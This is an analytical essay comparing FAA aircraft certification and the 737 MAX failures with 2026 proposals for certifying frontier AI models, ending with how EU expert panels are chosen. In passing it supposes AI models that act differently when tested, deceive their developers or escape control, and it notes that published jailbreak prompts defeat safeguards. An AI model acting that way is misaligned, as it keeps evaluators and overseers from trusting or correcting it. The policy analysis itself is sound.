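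The FAA first reserved the review of MCAS for itself, then late in the process handed final approval back to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Its staff concentrated on the engines and landing gear, which they considered riskier, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew of the MCAS redesign, and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its significance. The engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not find out, according to Courthouse News.

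### The two crashes

Shortly before the first crash, a mechanic fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. On the next flight MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew regained control after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain's log entry did not mention this remedy. The following day a new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

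The FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 an FAA risk analysis estimated that without a fix the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. FAA managers let the MAX keep flying because they expected warnings to pilots to contain the risk until Boeing delivered new software, which it aimed to finish by 12 April 2019. FAA staff drafted a report which concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, killing 157 people, and they never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events", as Gates reports. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after that crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

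The main faults that FAA (2022) lists in MCAS are its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser. Boeing's delegates had questioned the sensor and the repetition before certification. According to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the FAA set up a board of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate Boeing's redesign. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

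### What the 96 per cent figure counts

By 2018, a year after the FAA had approved the MAX, Boeing was certifying 96 per cent of its own work, according to an unnamed FAA official cited in a New York Times investigation of July 2019. The investigation made the figure well known, and critics often wrongly cite it as the share of the MAX that Boeing certified itself. The sentence that people usually quote does not specify whether the figure counts findings, documents or hours.

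For the MAX itself, the inspector general counted certification plans. The FAA delegated about a third of roughly 90 plans to Boeing at the start and nearly nine in ten by November 2016. Boeing did most of the work by this count too, but the percentage gives a trivial plan the same weight as a dangerous one. The FAA could have delegated just as many plans and still kept the review of MCAS for itself.

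### What the reviewers concluded

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao announced a special committee about two weeks after the second crash. Its chairs were a retired general who had run military transport and a former president of a pilots' union, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *DOT Panel to Review FAA Aircraft Certification Process* (2019). The other three members included a former chief operating officer of the FAA's air traffic organisation and a former airline safety executive. In January 2020 the committee called the certification process "effective" overall but recommended better coordination among FAA offices and formal safety management systems at manufacturers, according to the foundation's *Panel Calls FAA Aircraft Certification Process 'Effective,' Urges Enhanced Safety Measures*. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the proper process for the MAX, according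 to AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification*, and warned that dismantling the system could jeopardise safety.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review had reached a harsher verdict three months earlier. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, chartered it in June 2019, and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, led its 28 members. They came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019; AirInsight). They found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists, that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its delegates (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2019).

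Chao and members of Congress from both parties asked the Transportation Department's inspector general for a review. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) first published a timeline without recommendations. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The auditors also found that Boeing's delegates were not adequately independent. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

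The harshest review came in September 2020 from the Democratic staff of the House committee. They blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they called the result of regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

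### Why the verdicts differed

The reviewers' employers probably influenced the findings more than the officials who appointed them did. Bahrami worked for the agency under review and had earlier worked for the manufacturers' trade association, yet the review he chartered was much more critical than the Secretary's. Most members of that joint review worked for foreign regulators, which were independent of the FAA and had to decide whether to trust its certificates in future. Members of the Secretary's special committee had mostly built their careers in American aviation, which gave them knowledge but possibly also a shared confidence in the system. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao* (2020), Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, told Chao that the special committee's report "falls short". Two leading House Republicans praised it as an unbiased expert review.

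Party politics cannot account for all the criticism, because Senate Commerce Committee staff also investigated the FAA under a Republican chairman, Roger Wicker. The committee reported that Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. If they did, the inspector general, though independent, was limited to the information the agency chose to provide.

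Access to evidence made a clear difference between the reviews. Over 18 months, the House committee held five hearings, received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. Whistleblowers also came to it directly, and one supplied a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the delegates who responded perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. The special committee studied the process for a little over six months and did not examine the messages in which Boeing employees mocked the MAX and discussed concealing problems from regulators. Reporters were told that investigating e-mail traffic was not within the committee's "purview" (MarketBeat, 2020).

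The reviews' conclusions probably depended most on their mandates. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao commissioned a review of the FAA's procedures and of how the FAA and Boeing had applied them to the MAX, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The special committee and the inspector general agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process. The committee took this as evidence in favour of the process, while the auditors went on to ask what it had failed to reveal. House staff concluded that the rules were at fault, because a compliant model had crashed twice in five months. Their argument was stronger, because compliance can excuse the people who applied a rule without showing that the rule is sound. But two crashes of one model do not show that the FAA's process was failing for every other aircraft, and the special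 committee could reasonably consider a long record of safe flying.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Besides requiring the FAA to vet each delegate and limiting the delegation of safety-critical findings, the Act addressed the lack of disclosure about MCAS. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and face penalties for withholding it. The Act bars a manufacturer's managers from interfering with its delegates, protects the delegates' right to speak directly to the FAA, and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. It also directed the FAA to require safety management systems at manufacturers, as the special committee had recommended, and to reconsider its assumptions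 about how fast pilots react.

The FAA had accepted Boeing's argument that fitting the MAX with a standard system for ranking simultaneous warnings would be impractical and expensive. The Act also barred the agency from certifying airliners without such a system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, so Congress lifted the deadline for them that month, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Legislators may well have been right that pilots are safer when cockpits are similar throughout a fleet. Whether or not they were, they granted the exemption by public vote, and voters could hold them responsible for it.

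The FAA moved more slowly than Congress. Gates reported in 2021 that the FAA's target date for carrying out many of the inspector general's recommendations was almost five years away, partly because it wanted to agree changes with foreign regulators. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two of the 14 recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to update its rule on new technology in old aircraft models, which had let the MAX keep much of the 1967 design's approval.

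### The expert panel, the door plug and Boeing's authority today

The Act also required a panel of outside experts to review the safety culture of manufacturers with delegated authority. Its 24 members included people from airlines, engine makers, unions, NASA and the FAA. One, the aeronautical engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian crash. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against delegates through salaries and the ranking that decides who loses work first.

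On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and that nobody had refitted the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal. In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and supervision of factory workers, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor.

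Delegated certification had helped to cause the crashes, but it did not cause this accident in the same way. Since November 2019, FAA inspectors rather than Boeing's delegates had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, including the Alaska Airlines aircraft. An inspector who examines a finished aircraft will not see bolts behind an interior panel. Resuming this task made the FAA's responsibility clearer, but it did not by itself give inspectors better knowledge of the factory.

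After the door-plug accident, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factory. It left Boeing's delegated unit in place and in 2025 renewed the unit's authorisation for three years. In September 2025 it proposed about $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing, partly because an employee outside the unit had allegedly pressed a delegate to sign off a MAX that the delegate had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Later that month the FAA gave back some of the authority it had taken. Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks for the MAX and for the 787, whose certificates the FAA had taken over in 2022. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. In October 2025 it let Boeing raise MAX output to 42 a month.

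The FAA's argument is reasonable, since so little had been caught at the final signature. But the agency returned the authority within weeks of alleging the kind of pressure that the 2016 survey had recorded, so the arrangement's success depends on whether inspectors use the time in the factory.

### Capture, or too few people who knew too little

The FAA approved MCAS partly because Boeing gave it incomplete and misleading information. Boeing withheld its simulator result and presented the system as a minor addition. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the company also did not submit certification documents on the stronger MCAS. In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged.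 Boeing had not fully captured the FAA, because a fully captured regulator would have approved the system even if it had known the facts.

The FAA was also short of staff and communicated poorly. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 people, including 25 engineers or technical project managers, to oversee 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, or about 32 per overseer. Some FAA staff knew of the redesign, but others who needed to know did not. Better internal reporting could have fixed this without any change in Boeing's influence.

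Congress bears some of the responsibility for this thin oversight. In October 2018, three weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more fully to approved companies, a change that manufacturers wanted. If the FAA deferred to Boeing partly because legislators had told it to, it was following its mandate.

Other conduct comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires an industry to deliberately and repeatedly bend regulation towards its own interest. FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on design questions, including the 787's lightning protection, and the House Transportation Committee attributes this to requests from the company. In a draft internal FAA survey, 49 per cent of respondents did not expect the agency to address safety concerns, and many thought senior leaders cared too much about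 the industry's business goals. The survey answers are perceptions, and managers may overrule a specialist for good technical reasons. Proving capture would require examining each decision, and the public evidence covers only a few.

The case is stronger for Boeing's delegates, who exercised public authority while their employer controlled their pay. Besides the episodes involving MCAS, one delegate agreed in 2017 to postpone for three years the repair of an alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. The alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet, although the approved design included it. The House committee acknowledged that the delegates did not always break FAA rules by staying silent, but their silence consistently favoured Boeing's schedule and costs. Experiments with auditors paid by the firms they audit would lead one to expect this pattern.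 More FAA engineers and a duty to disclose would have helped with MCAS, but neither removes a delegate's reason to keep quiet.

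## Proposals to certify AI models as aircraft are certified

AI executives still treat the FAA as a model for oversight despite the 737 MAX reviews. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for outside scrutiny of frontier AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans. All three executives want independent tests before release, but they disagree about whether the government alone should have the final say. California has enacted part of a fourth design, in which private assessors with government credentials do the checking.

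As of December 2026, no American law requires a company to get approval before releasing an AI model. In September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

### An agency, an industry body and an international forum

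The proposal closest to aviation certification comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of these four risks and with protections against political favouritism.

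Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) adds details and is more tentative about blocking. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review that could dispute the developer's conclusions. Developers might go "evaluator shopping" for the least demanding one, so the government could rate evaluators and assign the better ones at random in high-stakes cases. Boeing, by contrast, proposes its own delegates, and the FAA approves or rejects them. The framework offers legislators a range of options for blocking. Under the most restrained option, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of a model. It would also have to ask a court for the remedy.

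By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other department could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

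The draft bill is far from FAA certification, in which the manufacturer has to prove its case and pays for any delay. Under the bill, a model goes on sale unless the government persuades a judge that disaster is close, so the public bears the risk of delay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would not need a judge's permission first, but the government would still have to act to stop a model.

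Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded private body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. He bases the idea on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power. It would write the test protocols and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests.

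Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved effective, passing it would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis does not specify who would judge its effectiveness, although that decision would turn an advisory panel into a certifier. Congress would presumably have to make the decision, since a private body cannot bar products from a market by itself. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Competitors who agree to hold back products normally risk an antitrust suit, like the one ASME faced over its boiler code, so that power would also need a statute.

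In the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The precedents he cited included global aviation rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that executives had discussed the idea with heads of government at a G7 summit two weeks earlier.

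International aviation works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards, and national authorities certify aircraft. If the FAA judges a country's safety oversight inadequate, it can stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. The standards bind because governments with valuable markets enforce them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) made a similar point about the executives' offer and recommended that governments and civil society help write the standards.

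OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a milder requirement than certification for the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI's role would be roughly that of the NTSB, which relies on a duty to respond to its recommendations. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would therefore be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out evaluations.

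### Private verifiers under licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators compete on method and price, and the government checks their results. Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a version using independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that the government licenses to check AI developers against publicly set goals.

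California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, licenses auditors of AI models but does not require developers to hire them. It also sets no level of risk that a model must stay below. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider grounds such as conflicts of interest and misstatements in audit reports. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. A developer's main incentive to hire an auditor is that, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

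Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, auditors must register before conducting any AI audit needed for compliance with state law, and they may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom then ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027, months ahead of the statutory deadline. He also asked experts to consider placing verifiers permanently inside frontier companies. Sen. McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, quotes the bill's author as saying that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would go further by having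 CAISI's director license and oversee such organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Which elected body stands behind each design

| Design | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who pays the testers | Elected body behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's FAA-style scheme | A government agency, or private evaluators that it authorises | The government; in Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge at the Commerce Department's request | Public or pooled funds in the framework; the draft bill lets developers pay | Congress, through an agency |
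| Hassabis's FINRA-style body | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later the body, by failing a model | Mostly industry | Congress and the President, through a supervisor he does not name |
| Altman's international forum | The forum's experts | The forum, by withholding access to models and markets | No funding plan reported | The governments that join |
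| OpenAI's plan for the United States | CAISI | Nobody | The federal budget | Congress, through the Commerce Department |
| Verification organisations under SB 813 | Private auditors that the state designates | Nobody | The developer, at market rates | The California Legislature and governor |

Amodei's agency would have the shortest chain of delegation from voters, because a congressional committee could summon its head as it summons the FAA Administrator. A standards body like Hassabis's would add a step, since Congress would question the supervising agency about a private board's decisions. In Altman's forum, each government would answer to its own voters, but nobody would answer to voters in countries outside the forum. EASA's management board has a similar structure, but the European Parliament can at least question EASA's director.

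California's verifiers will report directly to the Legislature every year. In these reports, they must summarise their methods and disclose changes in their governance and funding. They need not include findings about any model, so legislators will have to ask whether the audits are finding problems.

A framework that Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, released in October 2026 would put elected politicians much closer to the decision. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress itself to approve its charter, and would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Voters would know that Congress was responsible, but its members would face pressure from the companies' lobbyists and local employees. The Transportation Secretary is kept out of decisions on individual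 aircraft to avoid that kind of pressure.

### What nine auditing regimes have in common

The designs differ most on whether the tester should be a public body. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for a pattern in nine regimes, nearly all American, including aircraft certification and the regimes for radio devices, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then rated how "critical" each field was by combining the potential harm to third parties, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor sees.

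Public bodies did more in the more critical fields and in markets dominated by a few companies. In aviation they are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, where thousands of products pose modest risks, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should run the AI tests that examine a model's inner workings or touch on national security, and that private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

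This gives moderate support for Amodei's agency over purely private verification for the riskiest tests. The sample is small, the ratings rest on rough proxies such as the length of technical standards, and the researchers did not measure which regimes worked. Governments may also have taken over critical fields for historical reasons. The measure is limited even for aviation, which ranks high for public involvement although manufacturers' own employees do much of the work, and the FAA still missed the flaw in MCAS. A legislature that follows the pattern would still have to decide how much of the work the agency's own staff will do.

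### How far a frontier model resembles an aircraft

When Boeing applies for a type certificate, most of the rules already exist, and they include numerical requirements. The rules for frontier developers mostly concern procedure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four measures that recur in American state bills and foreign rules, among them a written safety framework, public disclosure and risk assessment. A developer could comply with all of these without its model passing any particular test. Aviation regulators also rely on procedure where they cannot measure, as with DO-178C for software. But that standard stays in force for years, whereas Hassabis expects AI tests to be revised perhaps quarterly and benchmarks to be retired once models saturate them.

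Test flights cannot show that an aircraft meets aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, because engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident. Instead, they measure how often individual parts fail, calculate how the failures combine, and compare the result with the record of a fleet that flies millions of hours a year. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA used such records to estimate how many more crashes an unrepaired MAX might suffer. AI developers have no equivalent of the flight hour. They can count conversations, but they would learn little from a billion harmless ones about the rare user who wants to make a pathogen, and nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate.

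Calculating risk from parts also requires a list of the parts and the ways each can fail. Boeing had such a list for the MAX and still rated the danger of a false MCAS activation too low. Nobody can write one for a trained model, whose behaviour arises from billions of numerical settings that no engineer designed individually. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing," Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that favours mandatory audits, told AP. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules, Amodei warns that requirements of little value can absorb 95 per cent of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Unlike a wing, a model may also behave differently when someone is testing it, and Hassabis wants tests for signs of deception.

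An AI model is easier to certify than an aircraft in one respect, because every copy can be exactly the same and the regulator does not have to check each one for manufacturing defects. But the developer can change the model's safeguards and tools overnight, and customers can connect it to software that no evaluator has seen. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require new documentation when a model becomes materially more capable or its safeguards materially weaker, a rule whose effect would depend heavily on how "materially" is interpreted. Boeing's failure to reanalyse the strengthened MCAS suggests that the developer should not decide whether a change matters.

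Pace is a larger obstacle. A new airliner takes years to certify, and the manufacturer waits if the work runs late. Hassabis allows up to 30 days, which leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. Anthropic's framework partly avoids the problem by having evaluators review a risk report that the developer issues at least every six months. These reviews resemble the FAA's factory audits more than type certification. They suit a fast-moving industry, but a new model could be on sale for months before an outsider judged it.

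The small number of AI developers favours certifying models as aircraft are certified. The FAA turned to company engineers partly because it had so many manufacturers and aircraft to oversee, and partly for their expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier AI developers and thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry, which does not yet exist. With so few companies, workload is a poor reason to let developers' employees make findings for the government, though expertise is a better one. A regulator overseeing only five companies will also depend heavily on them for information.

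The comparison with aircraft is weakest for deliberate misuse. Aircraft rules do consider attackers, for example by requiring reinforced cockpit doors, but most of them deal with parts that break and people who make mistakes. Two of Amodei's four risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, mainly involve people who want to cause harm. If a safeguard has a 1 in 200 chance of failing on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once is about 63 per cent after 200 attempts and over 99 per cent after 1,000. The failure rate of an aircraft part does not depend on anyone's intentions, but an attacker will keep trying and will tell others what worked. A certifier therefore has to consider who will have access. Aviation licenses its pilots, and AI has the beginnings of something similar. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first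 to partners that the government had approved.

The risk of misuse also makes findings harder to publish. The FAA can announce that an aircraft needs new bonding plates because few people could exploit that information, but an evaluator who publishes the prompt that defeated a safeguard helps others defeat it too. SB 813 lets verifiers redact their reports, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish a view on whether the developer's redactions were justified. These rules give voters some assurance that reports are not redacted merely to avoid embarrassment, though somebody with a security clearance and a duty to the legislature would have to read the full version. Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason for public bodies to run such tests themselves.

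### Whether certification would protect the largest developers

Companies rarely ask for regulation that would hurt them, and critics have noted that large AI companies are among those asking for certification. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. This is consistent with Stigler's theory of capture, in which industries seek regulation that benefits them.

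Supporters usually reply that the rules would exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exclude university laboratories and young companies. Hassabis would exempt every model below his frontier benchmarks, regardless of who built it.

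A start-up with little revenue that built an extremely capable model would be exempt from Anthropic's rules but not Hassabis's. Anthropic's test protects newcomers better, but it would miss a dangerous model from a small company. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that training such a model may come to require less computing power and that a capability threshold may become necessary. Each step toward that threshold would bring smaller developers back under the rules. Jayapal's plan has no size exemption, so even AI companies worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority.

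Thresholds also don't determine who writes the rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and FAA history suggests that companies that help design a scheme tend to be pleased with it. Large developers might also gain because Anthropic's draft bill and OpenAI's plan would both override some state laws. None of this is capture yet by Carpenter and Moss's test, since a company may sincerely want a rule that also suits it. The objection is a good reason to give smaller developers a voice in setting thresholds and to require the agency to review them often, which Anthropic proposes it do every year. It is a weaker reason to reject certification, because without certification the largest companies decide for themselves what is safe to release.

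### Reports, investigators and recalls

Some of aviation's methods do not depend on knowing how to test the product, and incident reporting is the easiest of these to copy. Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the government. What counts as a critical incident matters more than the deadline. Anthropic counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, counts any loss of control, so the government would also hear about near misses. The flight before the Lion Air crash was a near miss, and its captain recorded it incompletely in the log. AI regulators would learn most from cases in which somebody stopped the model in time, so the broader definition is better. A regulator that does not punish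 prompt and honest reports would also receive more of them.

Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals and SB 813 all leave out a separate investigator. Hassabis's standards body would work with developers on serious flaws that appear after release, so it would be examining models it had passed. The NTSB could criticise the FAA over the 787's batteries because the NTSB had not approved them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents for Congress. Its members answer directly to voters, but a caucus cannot demand a company's records and has no laboratory. An AI investigator would need both, along with a right to published replies. It would not need the power to block anything, so legislators could create one before they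 settle the argument about licensing.

The practice of withdrawing approval also carries over from aviation to AI. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for nearly three weeks. The administration may have been right about the danger, but it had no procedure like the FAA's. When the FAA grounds an aircraft, it acts under a safety statute, describes the unsafe condition, and sets out what the manufacturer must do before it can fly again. A law on AI could require the same when the government withdraws a model.

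A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, more easily than an airline can ground a fleet. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical settings needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. For those models a regulator has no equivalent of an airworthiness directive, which orders repairs to aircraft already in service, and must rely entirely on the check before release.

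## How panel members are chosen

Somebody has to choose the specialists who judge AI models, whether they work for a government agency, an industry body or licensed auditors. In 2025 and 2026 the European Union, the United Nations and California each selected experts to advise on AI. None of these expert groups can block a model's release, but a legislature appointing a more powerful panel would face most of the same choices.

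### Sixty seats on the EU's Scientific Panel

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and can alert it to dangerous models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the Commission control over nearly every step of the selection. The Commission decides how many members to appoint, up to 60, after consulting a board of national representatives. It then writes the criteria, issues a public call and chooses from the applicants.

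The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) announced the call for applications on 16 June 2025 and gave candidates until 14 September. Each had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), including testing what models can do, cyberattacks, biological and nuclear misuse, and measuring the computing power used in training. Candidates also needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and a record of research on AI or its effects. More than 1,000 people applied, or about 17 for each seat, according to a spokesman for a technical university in Ostrava quoted in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the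 60 members on 1 June 2026.

The Commission had to appoint between one and three nationals of each EU country and of each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which follow many EU rules without being members. It could leave a country out if no qualified candidate applied or if the panel would otherwise lack essential expertise. Nationals of these 30 countries had to hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60.

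Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, blamed national governments for the quotas. The Commission needed their approval for the panel's rules, and Zenner's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) says they used this power to get a seat each. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could all supply an expert on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use its right to make exceptions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had defended the quotas in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), arguing that they stop a few countries from dominating. It also welcomed the seats left for other nationalities, because expertise on AI risk is scarce everywhere and Europeans would still hold the deciding votes.

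The European Commission's published list has 49 members from 29 of the 30 quota countries, counted by nationality. Every EU country has a member, including Malta and Cyprus, and Liechtenstein is the only quota country without one. The other 11 members are nationals of other countries, including Canada, China, Egypt and the United States. The list does not settle the argument with Zenner, because the Commission must publish the names and declarations of the people it appoints but not of those it turned down. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a quota kept out a stronger candidate. The quotas do give each national government, which answers to its own voters, some reason to accept the panel's advice.

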